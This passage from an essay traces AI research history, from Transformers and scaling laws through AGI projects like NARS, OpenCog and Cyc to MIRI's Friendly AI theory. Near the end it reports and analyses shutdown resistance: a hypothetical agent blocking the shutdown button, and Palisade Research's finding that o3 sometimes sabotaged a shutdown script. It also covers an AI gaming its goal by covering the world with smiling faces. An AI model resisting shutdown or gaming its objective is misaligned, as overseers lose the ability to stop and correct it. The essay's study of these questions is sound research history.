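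The square root is a small example of method experience. Earlier experiments on translation had shown that this kind of scoring worked poorly when keys were long. Vaswani's team suspected the scores became too large, because a sum of *d* independent products, each with variance 1, has variance *d*. Large scores put almost all the weight on one word, so training hardly changes the network. Dividing by √*d*, which was 8 in their model, brings the variance back to 1.

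The Transformer scored 28.4 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a scale up to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. It beat the best earlier system by two points and used less than a third of the computation. Training took three and a half days on eight processors. The team also trained it to analyse the grammatical structure of sentences, to see whether the design would work on another task. With most settings unchanged from translation and only 40,000 training sentences, it beat all but one of the earlier parsers trained on the same data. Vaswani and colleagues planned to try images, audio and video next.

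Very little linguistics went into the design of the Transformer. Ellie Pavlick, who teaches computer science and linguistics at Brown University, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, gave a talk in which he stressed how little the design drew on insights about language, to the point of "almost trolling" his audience. But the design drew a good deal on translation research. Researchers had introduced attention in 2014 to connect each word of a translation with the relevant words of the original. The Transformer team kept that mechanism and dropped the word-by-word processing. The new network could process a whole passage in parallel during training, which made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text.

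### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

Alec Radford, who had led the work on reviews, then combined text prediction with the Transformer. GPT-1, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters and learned from several thousand unpublished books. After a little extra training on labelled examples of each task, it beat the previous best results on nine of twelve language tests. Amodei, by then at OpenAI, told Patel that this work convinced him that a good language model was "halfway to everywhere". But he told the venture capital firm a16z that GPT-2 was the decisive moment, so it is unclear exactly when he became confident.

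Early in 2026 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that GPT-1 had not generalised well because it was trained on such a narrow range of text. GPT-2 had up to 1.5 billion parameters and learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Amodei recalls giving it a list of house sizes and prices. It continued the pattern, performing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and a user could often get it to perform a new task by describing it in a few lines, so developers no longer needed a separate round of training for each test.

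### The scaling laws

A few months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how much a larger model should help. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. When there was enough data and training, the loss followed a simple formula:

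L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary and the positions of words. Each tenfold increase in N divides the loss by 10^0.076, or about 1.19, which lowers it by about 16 per cent. The formula gives a loss of 2.83 for 100 million parameters and 2.38 for a billion, so the geometric mean of the probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 5.9 to 9.3 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

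The loss followed similar laws for data and computing power. The network's shape mattered much less. Kaplan's team found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 raised the loss by only a few per cent. A company could therefore use cheap experiments with small models to estimate how well a very expensive one would perform.

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data. For ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same computation as DeepMind's earlier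 Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The new rule of thumb was about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers now often go far beyond this, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. It attributes Kaplan's mistake to measurements from models early in their training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the vocabulary parameters because this made the curves cleaner, but in small models those are a large share of the total. In a six-layer model of width 512, for example, they counted about 19 million parameters and left out 26 million. In new experiments on tiny models, changing which parameters were counted reproduced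 both teams' answers, while changing the training schedules did not. If this explanation is right, a reasonable decision about which parameters to count led companies to build models that were too large for their data.

Here too, companies began to rely on the scaling laws before anyone could explain them. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the laws were still almost entirely an empirical fact. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, offer what they call the first theory that predicts the exponents for real text when data are the limit. The predictions are based on how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found scaling laws even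 in artificial data without power laws, although a common suggestion had been that scaling laws come from power laws already in the data.

The laws also did not predict particular abilities, such as arithmetic, which builders most wanted to know about. Amodei compares loss to the average weather and these abilities to the weather on one day. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that as models grow, some abilities improve steadily, others level off and some get worse. People still had to build and test each model to find out what it could do.

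### A physicist and his team

Jared Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University when he led this research with Sam McCandlish. He had not spent a career on translation or grammar, so one of the most influential results in the field did not require that experience. His training may have helped, since physicists often ignore detail and measure how one quantity changes with another.

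However, several of Kaplan's co-authors were very experienced with language models. According to the paper's list of contributions, Radford, Tom Brown, Rewon Child and Scott Gray developed the fast version of the Transformer used in the experiments. Radford also helped prepare the text datasets, and Amodei, who had seen similar curves at Baidu, gave guidance throughout. Kaplan could do without much of this experience because his colleagues had it. Baidu's researchers had also published similar curves more than two years earlier, so the discovery did not require a physicist either. The case is good evidence that a newcomer can lead such work, but not that a whole team of newcomers could have done it.

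### What language researchers lost

Specialists in natural language processing, the field that tries to make computers handle human language, had a different experience. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former researchers in the field. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the topics of his recent students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, saw entire types of research become uninteresting or impractical for academics. Some doctoral students formed support groups.

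Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, used to work a lot on sentiment classification, the problem that a single unit in Radford's network had handled well. He says such questions are now peripheral. Nineteen interviews cannot establish how common these losses were, but they show that years of good work on a narrow task can lose most of their value very quickly.

Many specialists did not expect this. McCoy remembers that his research team dismissed Transformers in 2017 as a passing fad. Potts gave GPT-3 logic questions to prove that it had only memorised its answers, and then had to admit to his group that it was "much more than a party trick". In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, researchers in the field surveyed their colleagues about controversial claims. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, thought the people who expected scaling to lead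 to general intelligence were completely crazy.

While Sam Bowman was a professor at New York University, he checked the results that people submitted to a benchmark's public ranking. He noticed that more and more of them came from scaling up old or simple ideas, and concluded that scale would soon produce powerful general systems. This routine work taught him something about methods that he could not have learned from any one task. He now works at Anthropic.

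Some researchers deny that the old problems are solved. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen says language is not "done", and Emily Bender of the University of Washington regards the move to chatbots as a dead end. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Their argument is about understanding, and that question remained unsettled as language models took over many of the field's tasks. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India gives a more practical example of what specialists can still contribute. If a maths problem about sharing a key lime pie is translated literally into Hindi, most readers in India will not know what the pie is.

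### Office work as training

By 2026 AI companies were again training their models on narrow tasks. A general model first learns from text and then practises in simulated workplaces, called environments, where it edits spreadsheets, sends messages, navigates websites or repairs code. Software checks the result and rewards success. This method, reinforcement learning, also produced the reasoning models.

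Patel argued to Amodei that a machine that learned as people do could pick up Excel on the job, so the need to build in such skills one by one suggests that developers are missing a basic learning algorithm. Amodei answered that developers do not aim to cover every skill. In his view, GPT-1 learned from narrow text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from broad text and could do things it had never practised. He thinks the same will happen as training exercises spread from maths competitions to code and then to other work. He said models already carry skills over from tasks a computer can check to tasks it cannot.

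He agreed that it was puzzling that models need so much more text than people do. He suggested that training is comparable partly to evolution and partly to learning, because a network starts from random numbers and a brain does not. This might explain the amount of text, but as Patel pointed out, it does not explain why a model that can already learn quickly from its instructions would need so many separate exercises.

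In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at what they practise and at little else. He notes that they could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. Most text about a job describes it or gives advice rather than recording each step of the work. Reed compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is the work, and models have improved faster at programming than at most other jobs. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for models and describes each one as a week's work by one engineer to fix one observed failure in a leading model.

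The Mechanize example shows how long an exercise takes to build, but the dispute is about how much the exercise improves a model at other tasks. A week spent on one spreadsheet error would be worthwhile if it also improved the model's accounting and its travel bookings. A company could test for this by training models on more and more kinds of office work and measuring whether they also improve at several kinds left out of the training. Patel observed that no scaling law for this stage of training is publicly known. Reed concedes that he may have misjudged how well this training generalises, but in May 2026 he had seen no compelling evidence that it did. GPT-6 Astra's later results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count somewhat against his view.

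If Amodei is right, developers need enough variety in the exercises and someone who can write a reliable check for each, but no single exercise matters much. Reed's view would make domain knowledge important again, despite "The Bitter Lesson", because developers would need people who know what good work looks like in every job they want a model to do. Reed also thinks much of the necessary data will come only from using AI in real jobs, so he expects organisations that hold detailed records of their own work to have far more bargaining power than they realise.

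## Researchers who built general systems directly

Amodei and Reed disagree, but both expect general systems to grow out of practice on particular tasks. In the early 2000s, a small group of researchers thought this was the wrong approach. They wanted to design a complete mind from the start, and they adopted the name AGI to distinguish their work from the rest of the field.

### A field of its own

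Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin spent several years assembling *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), a collection of papers by people who shared this aim. They separated AGI work from narrow AI and from the work of pure theorists, who ask what intelligence is without going into the technical details of building it. AGI researchers try to build, in the short term, software that controls itself and can learn to solve problems its designers never told it about. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted that none of the approaches in their book had been "terribly successful yet". They had heard serious estimates for the arrival of AGI ranging from five years to several centuries.

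About 40 researchers attended the group's first workshop in 2006. An annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Pei Wang of Temple University, another founder, tells this history in his online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), which has the same title as the book and which he last updated in February 2026. He writes that many in the group saw AGI as simply the original goal of AI, and added the "G" because people working on specific problems had taken over the old name.

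Goertzel and Pennachin thought that solving small problems in isolation contributed much less to building a complete system than most researchers assumed, because the best way to build one part of a mind on its own is often very different from the best way to build it inside the whole. A chess program, for instance, can store positions in a form that would be useless to a program that had to discuss the game. In the *Introduction* to a later collection, published in 2012, Wang and Goertzel added that AI had split into so many specialities that it would be hard, if possible at all, to put the parts together. They respected the practical achievements of narrow AI, but saw no clear progress from them towards general-purpose systems.

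Wang and Goertzel were right that combining specialized systems would not produce a general one. Today's language models are single networks, and even in speech recognition Baidu got better results by replacing a chain of separate parts with a neural network. But they also concluded that a general system has to be "designed and developed differently", usually from a blueprint of the whole. The Transformer's inventors had no such blueprint and were trying to improve translation.

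### Nilsson's complaint from inside the field

Some leaders of mainstream AI were also unhappy with its direction. Nils Nilsson of Stanford had helped build Shakey, one of the first robots to plan its own actions. His paper *Eye on the Prize* (1995) described how the field had moved from general problem-solving to "performance programs", each competent in one small area. He predicted a return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do. This has largely happened, since language models now use search engines and run code. In Nilsson's scheme, the designers of a general system need not have written the narrow programs it uses.

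In 2005 Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints his sample of 22 such jobs, which includes proofreader, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Some colleagues thought the test far too difficult. Nilsson replied that people do all of those jobs, so human-level AI must be able to do at least that.

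He argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of the jobs, rather than automating the jobs one at a time. His test cannot distinguish the two approaches, because a thousand separate programs could score as well as one system that had learned a thousand jobs. A tester would also have to record how much new work each job required, which is close to Chollet's later idea of measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills.

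In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, a lecture to Stanford students, Nilsson (2008) reviewed the skills that AI researchers had programmed, such as playing games and recognising speech, and asked whether some combination of them would amount to human-level AI. He asked the same about general processes such as search, learning and logical reasoning. He answered that people would have to wait and see, though he noted that little work was being done towards the larger goal.

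### Inside NARS

Wang based his own system, NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), on a definition of intelligence. *Objective and Path*, his course notes, defines it as the ability to adapt to the environment "while working with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited processing power, must respond in real time, and has to accept tasks nobody planned for. Wang therefore gave NARS no axioms (statements it must treat as certain), so it can revise any of its beliefs.

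A belief in NARS typically says that one thing is a kind of another, for example that birds are flyers. It carries two numbers that summarise the evidence. If *w* is the total amount of evidence and *w*⁺ the amount in favour, then

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*

confidence = *w* / (*w* + 1)

Frequency records how often the statement has held. Confidence records how much evidence there is, so it approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it. (The 1 in the formula is the usual setting, which a designer can change.)

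If a user tells NARS that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety flies, the program by default gives each statement a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9.

1. From the two statements it guesses that birds fly. One example is weak support, and the program counts it as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a piece of evidence. The guess has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.45.
2. A second flying bird doubles the evidence and raises the confidence to 0.62.
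3. The user then describes a penguin that does not fly. The frequency falls to 0.67, because two of the three examples fit, but the confidence rises to 0.71, because there are now more examples.
4. When the user mentions a new bird, NARS concludes that it flies, with a frequency of 0.67 and a confidence of 0.43. Confidence drops at each step of an argument, so long chains of reasoning end in weak conclusions.

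The program never has time to process all its beliefs and tasks, so it groups them by concept and gives each item a priority. In every cycle it picks a concept, then a task and a belief within that concept, favouring those with high priority, and applies whatever rules fit the pair. An item's priority rises when it proves useful and falls when it is neglected. When memory fills up, the program discards the lowest-priority items. It can report its best answer so far at any moment and improve it later.

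Later versions of NARS handle actions the same way. The system collects evidence that an action in a given situation leads to a certain result, and takes the action when that result is one of its goals. One version, by Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse, learned to play simple forms of Pong and Space Invaders. The team also worked with researchers at Cisco on a system that used a neural network to recognise cars and pedestrians in street camera footage, and then reasoned about the traffic.

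These demonstrations do show one program learning different things from little experience, but they are small. In Pong, NARS received statements about whether the ball was to the left or right of the bat, whereas DeepMind's Atari system worked from pixels. Finding the right concepts is the hard part of many tasks, and in these demonstrations people or a neural network had already supplied many of them.

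### OpenCog's several methods

NARS uses one kind of reasoning for everything. Goertzel's OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of his and Pennachin's earlier Novamente system, combines several methods. They include probabilistic reasoning, an evolutionary search for useful small programs, and a procedure for deciding what deserves attention. All of them read from and write to one shared store of knowledge. Goertzel hopes that when one process gets stuck, another will help it, which he calls cognitive synergy.

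OpenCog's developers hypothesized that the complete design, running on a network of reasonable size, would reach and surpass human-level intelligence. Wang reports that they first concentrated on controlling simple characters in virtual worlds and also experimented with a small humanoid robot. They have since been rewriting the software from scratch under the name Hyperon. Goertzel argued in 2023 that enlarging language models will not be a practical route to human-level AGI, but that they could be important parts of a system like his.

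### Cyc and forty years of common sense

Douglas Lenat came to general AI after writing two programs, in the 1970s and early 1980s, that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. One of them, Eurisko, designed fleets that won a war-game tournament. Both programs started well but later stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that they had too little knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense in formal logic.

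People entered statements that nobody normally needs to say. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995). Cyc's inference software could combine such statements to answer questions. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat expected that once people had entered enough of them, Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and even run its own scientific experiments.

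The team had expected to enter at least a million facts, and it passed that number in about 1994. The breakthrough did not come, so the team kept adding more. According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project eventually took 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) announced that Cyc was ready for use after 31 years. Cyc found paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to turn doctors' questions about past patients into database searches. But Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and says that the secrecy of Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), but says he never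 managed to use it.

Hanson defended Cyc on his blog in December 2008, during a long debate with Yudkowsky. He thought Lenat had reasonably concluded from Eurisko that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and that their architecture matters less than people think. He argued that researchers who started every project from scratch would never build up enough knowledge, so somebody had to enter it until a system could read for itself. Yudkowsky had praised Eurisko highly, and Hanson suggested that its admirers should take Lenat's conclusion seriously.

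Yudkowsky replied that repeating statements is not knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in such a program with a random string and seeing what the program could still do. A rule about tables would then only connect meaningless symbols, and it would not help a robot recognise a table or saw one in half. This is a good objection to calling Cyc's rules understanding, but it is weaker against Hanson's practical point, because a program can draw useful conclusions from symbols that only its users understand.

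Language models provide better evidence about Cyc. Hanson and Lenat were right that a general system needs an enormous amount of ordinary knowledge, but language models learned a great deal of it from text, without people typing it in first. Lenat had planned for Cyc to learn by reading only in a second stage, after people had typed in statements he thought so obvious that they were unlikely to appear even in children's books. Writers seldom say that people must be awake to eat, but they constantly describe people who wake up and then have breakfast. A network can learn the connection by predicting such text, much as Radford's learned to recognize the mood of a review.

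The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, still defends the aim of Doug Lenat's Cyc project. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, he argues that somebody must get machines to represent and reason about common sense, even if nobody does it with Cyc. Cyc also had one clear advantage over language models, since it could show every step of an argument and the rule behind it.

### "Above-Average AI Scientists"

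Yudkowsky himself contributed to Goertzel and Pennachin's collection. In September 2008 he harshly criticised his fellow AGI researchers in *Above-Average AI Scientists*. He thought the people at AGI conferences were rather better than those at an ordinary AI conference, but clearly below the leaders of mainstream AI, such as McCarthy and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. He argued that brilliant people attempted general AI in the early days because nobody knew how hard it was. By 2008, he thought, someone of Norvig's ability knew what he could and could not do and made his name in mainstream AI, so AGI attracted people who did not see the difficulty.

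Yudkowsky's main example was a creationist who ran a funded AGI project at a large corporation. Yudkowsky thought nobody could understand minds well enough to build one while rejecting evolution, the process that produced them. He also wrote that the man had better academic credentials and many more years of experience than Yudkowsky himself. His complaint was therefore about ability and judgement, which work in a narrow field such as speech recognition would not have fixed.

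This is one participant's impression. Yudkowsky did no counting or testing and relied largely on how people talked. Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky might be impressed by the same outward signs that had made the famous people famous. In the comments, Yudkowsky acknowledged the force of this point but answered that he had no better standard and was making only coarse distinctions.

A commenter signing as "Ben G", evidently Goertzel, replied that he did not trust Yudkowsky to assess people who thought very differently from himself. He wrote that there may be many kinds of intelligent thinking and that nobody yet knew which would lead to AGI. Though a lifelong atheist, he saw no reason why a creationist could not solve the scientific and engineering problems. Aaronson defended the program he had attempted at twelve, saying he had learned something from it, and suggested that people actually building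 systems might succeed at something even if they failed at AGI. Yudkowsky answered that a person can also learn something by taking apart an alarm clock, and that anyone who wants to learn should get a textbook. Another commenter objected that many very smart people learn more from failing at hard problems.

Some contributors to the 2007 collection did very important work before or after it. Łukasz Kaiser, who wrote its chapter on searching for programs, became one of the eight inventors of the Transformer. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who wrote two chapters, had introduced with Sepp Hochreiter the type of network that Radford later adapted to read Amazon reviews. Legg, who had suggested the book's title, co-founded DeepMind. These examples don't refute a claim about the average conference-goer, but they show that the community included very able people. Their most influential results came from training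 neural networks rather than from the designs in the book.

In another comment under Yudkowsky's post, a reader suspected that AGI would come through small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine. That now looks perceptive, because researchers at Google introduced the Transformer nine years later.

### Why these projects fell behind

Wang still lists NARS, OpenCog and Cyc among the active AGI projects in 2026, alongside ChatGPT. None of the three has come near the range of tasks that language models can do. Wang would not accept this comparison. He distinguishes systems that can solve every problem people can solve, which is how most people now understand AGI, from systems that can *try* to solve any problem they can represent. NARS is the second kind. This aim is coherent, but a system can meet it while solving very few problems, so outsiders have few ways to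 discover that the theory is wrong.

A lack of narrow experience explains little of the result. Before Novamente, Pennachin had led projects in data mining and information retrieval, and the team used Novamente itself to find patterns in biological data. Lenat had more practical experience than most of his critics. That experience even led him towards Cyc, because he had watched his own programs stop producing new ideas and thought he knew what they lacked.

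Lack of computing power is a more serious excuse for the results of OpenCog and NARS. Neural networks also looked unpromising in 2006, and without faster processors they might still. But Radford's team got a promising result with modest hardware, and Baidu's researchers could plot how errors fell as they added data. Anyone who blames computing power needs a similar curve, showing that OpenCog or NARS gets steadily better at tasks outsiders care about as it receives more processors or experience. The excuse hardly works for Cyc, since faster computers would not have helped people type in rules.

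The best explanation for Cyc's failure is that its theory was wrong. Its designers reached thirty times their original target without getting the result they had predicted. A wrong theory probably explains the other two projects as well, but this is less certain because nobody has tested either design at anything near the scale of a modern language model. Wang and Goertzel themselves warned that an error in a project's theory eventually shows up in the project, and that engineers can rarely repair it.

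Narrow tasks could have helped these researchers notice such an error sooner. The builders of a speech recogniser can measure the percentage of words it gets wrong, so they find out within days whether a change has helped. The designer of a complete mind may have to wait years for the parts to work together, and can always blame a disappointing result on the missing parts.

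## The Singularity Institute and theory before practice

NARS, OpenCog and Cyc were programs that people could run and test. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, decided that it had to settle a good deal of theory before writing such a program. It originally planned to build a seed AI, which *Seed AI* defines as an AGI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code. Yudkowsky then concluded that such a system would be extremely dangerous unless its goals were good for people and stayed good through every rewrite. He called a system that met this condition a Friendly AI. By 2013, when the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its research was mainly mathematical.

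Aaronson had used unanswered questions as a reason to work on something else, but Yudkowsky thought they were urgent and tried to recruit people to answer them.

### Who the institute wanted

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky wrote a page of advice called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". He asked for extraordinary intelligence and recommended studying cognitive science, evolutionary psychology, information theory and computer programming. He put programming last because he thought the theory of AI was much harder than the practice, so anyone who could learn the theory would soon pick up the rest. He judged other AGI researchers by a similar standard in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, where he doubted that anyone who still believed in irreducible mental substances could know enough about cognition to build a mind.

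His 2008 chapter on AI and global risk explains why he placed so little value on existing training. Decades of adjustment had made neural networks powerful, he wrote, but their users could not see how the networks reached decisions, and the people who perfected them had not been thinking about Friendly AI. He therefore thought that people skilled with neural networks were skilled with the wrong tools. He wanted funders to pay brilliant young scientists, even unproven ones, to study Friendly AI full-time for several years.

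The same chapter retells a story about a network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Nobody has traced the story to a real experiment, but the problem it illustrates, the shortcut learning that Mitchell describes, is well documented. Even Yudkowsky's case for theory therefore drew on a lesson about classifiers, which are narrow AI.

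The institute later recruited mainly mathematicians and computer scientists. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* explains that Friendly AI would require new mathematics, and that young people are better at inventing it, more open to radical ideas and less tied to a career. A commenter on the institute's plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, objected that the team seemed to have room for only one philosophically inclined person, and asked how the mathematicians would catch his mistakes.

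### The research guide

MIRI's 2014 research guide told newcomers that Friendly AI theory "isn't about implementation, it's about figuring out how to ask the right questions". It recommended textbooks on set theory, logic, computability and probability, followed by MIRI's own papers and workshops, and did not include training a neural network.

Most of the problems in the guide assume that the AI has as much computing power as it needs, as long as the amount is finite. Goertzel's remark that AGI would be trivial without limits on time and memory suggests that this assumption removes the difficulty. MIRI answered that nobody could specify a Friendly AI even without those limits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky compared skipping that specification to trying to build a theorem-prover without knowing what an ideal one would do with infinite computing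 power.

One problem in the guide is how to reason about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, a person may know exactly how a complicated machine works but not have time to work out which of two chutes a ball will come out of. Standard probability theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Other problems in the guide are how to build an agent that lets people shut it down and how an AI can approve changes to itself.

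### An agent that has to trust its successor

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, using a formal system T (a fixed set of axioms and rules). It is considering whether to build a successor that is at least as capable and that also acts only on safety proofs in T.

1. Whenever the successor acts, there will be a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. The first AI cannot check all those proofs in advance, because the successor will meet situations that nobody has foreseen.
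3. It therefore needs a general principle, that whatever T proves is true. For any statement φ, it must be able to prove in T that "if T proves φ, then φ".
4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ itself.

An AI that could prove the principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "1 = 2" and, for any action, "this action is safe". For "1 = 2", the principle amounts to the claim that T never proves 1 = 2, which means that T is consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

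The AI can trust a successor that uses a weaker system. But that successor can trust only a still weaker one, so an AI meant to improve with each rewrite loses some of its power to prove things every time. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

Several attempts to get around the obstacle gave the AI too much trust in itself. For example, an AI might have to press a button eventually, but on any day it chooses. On Monday it reasons that it need not press the button, since its successor on Tuesday will make sure that somebody does. The successor reasons the same way about Wednesday, and so on, so nobody ever presses the button. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with a tiny margin of error, but it had this flaw too.

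Ten years of work on classifiers would not prepare anyone for this problem. Classifiers label pictures, a task that doesn't involve judging whether to trust another reasoner. Their designers learn how much data a classifier needs and how to tell whether it has memorised its examples. That knowledge doesn't help with Löb's theorem, which holds regardless of how much data or computing power is available.

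It is less clear that the problem matters for real AI. No current system decides what to do by proving theorems about its successors, and Yudkowsky said in 2013 that a real AI might use another approach where the obstacle never arises. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he found it extremely hard to isolate parts of Friendly AI that were that precise.

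### The complaint that there was nothing to work on

Three years earlier, a critic writing as multifoliaterose had raised this difficulty in a post about Friendly AI research and "taskification". He distinguished tasks from problems. Making a peanut butter sandwich is a task for someone who has bread, peanut butter and a knife, but a problem for someone who has no bread. He doubted that researchers could make systematic progress on Friendly AI, because nobody had broken the problem down into tasks. He pointed out that people remember the difficult problems that were solved and forget the rest. Mathematicians have wondered since ancient Greece whether there are infinitely many perfect numbers (numbers such as 6 that equal the sum of their smaller divisors), and they still don't know.

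He could imagine a route to AGI, through practical approximations to an ideal design like AIXI. But he could not see how anyone would begin to make an AGI recognise human beings as special, let alone treat them well, before people knew what it would be made of. He thought copying the brain of a trusted and highly intelligent person was a more promising way to reduce the risk.

A visiting fellow at the institute replied that people there had lists of hundreds of subproblems and were trying to combine them into a plan. He admitted that they didn't know which ones needed solving or whether they had stated them correctly. The critic welcomed this and said he had no objection to research on how to divide up the problem.

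Yudkowsky gave a better reply in his 2008 chapter. He wrote that being unable to make progress on Friendly AI yet does not mean people do not need it, and that they should find a way out of that position as fast as possible. This is a good reason to look for tasks, but it does not show that mathematics was the place to find them. The critic's point about the make-up of an AGI was a reason to expect that many of the tasks would appear only once people had something like an AGI to examine.

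### Details that are invisible from a distance

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2013, gave another reason for technical work. He told his visitors in the recorded conversation that he did not expect to learn certain things about strategy through armchair philosophy, and that people would learn them by trying to build the systems. Elsewhere he gave the example of nanotechnology. People who work through the physics find that "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they have consumed everything, is probably easier to avoid than some other dangers, although it seems like the worst danger from a distance.

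Muehlhauser's reasoning closely resembles the experience argument, except that the experience comes from working out a design on paper. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, for example, Yudkowsky asked Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, to describe an agent that pursues a goal but does not resist when people shut it down.

Steinhardt first suggested a computer that halts whenever a certain input changes to 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the computer, and that an intelligent agent would build another computer without that property. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that gets as much of what it wants as it can, but always shuts down when it receives the signal. Yudkowsky asked whether this agent would put its hand in the way if it saw somebody reach for the shutdown button. Steinhardt agreed it would.

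They had exposed two flaws without running a program. But Steinhardt concluded that the difficult version of the problem depended on several others and was the wrong one to work on first. In another discussion, a sceptic asked Muehlhauser what strategic information the mathematical workshops had produced, and he answered, "Very little so far".

The shutdown problem turned out to be relevant. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down while it was solving a series of maths problems. In some runs it did this even though it had been explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The theorists had predicted that capable agents would resist shutdown because an agent that is switched off cannot finish its task. It is less certain that o3 resisted for that reason, since its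 training may have rewarded it for getting past obstacles.

### A laboratory where people can "poke your AI"

Two other visitors in 2013 disagreed with MIRI about timing. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, agreed that Friendly AI was incredibly hard and thought people should therefore wait for better tools. He said the right laboratory would be one where "you're able to poke your AI", and that pure theory was a poor substitute. Dario Amodei, who had not yet joined Baidu, asked why an AI containing a statistical vision system should be unsafe just because people could not see how it recognised things.

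Yudkowsky's main answer was what he called context change. He accepted the statistical inference that an AI that has behaved well in a thousand random trials will probably behave well in another trial of the same kind. But he argued that an AI that becomes much more intelligent is no longer in the same kind of situation. He imagined an AI that seeks to make people smile. While it is weak, it can only do this by making them happy, so its record looks perfect. Once it is powerful enough, it can cover the world in pictures of smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt thought this was a strangely bad design for an AI, and that anything so brittle would break down long before it became dangerous.

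The conversation also shows what MIRI could miss by staying away from practical work. A year after AlexNet, Yudkowsky said of neural networks, "They're still there but they lost, right?" Steinhardt replied that they were the hottest thing around. Yudkowsky then distinguished the newer networks from the older ones and said that researchers now cared more about transparent internals. A student who trained models would have known that neural networks had not lost. The mistake mattered because neural networks were the kind of system that would later need to be made safe.

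However, Yudkowsky had also made a good prediction about opaque systems. For a chapter on machine ethics with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he suggested the example of a bank whose neural network rejects black applicants without being given their race, because it uses something correlated with race. He had not expected this to come true, but by 2013 he believed that something very like it had.

### MIRI's own verdict

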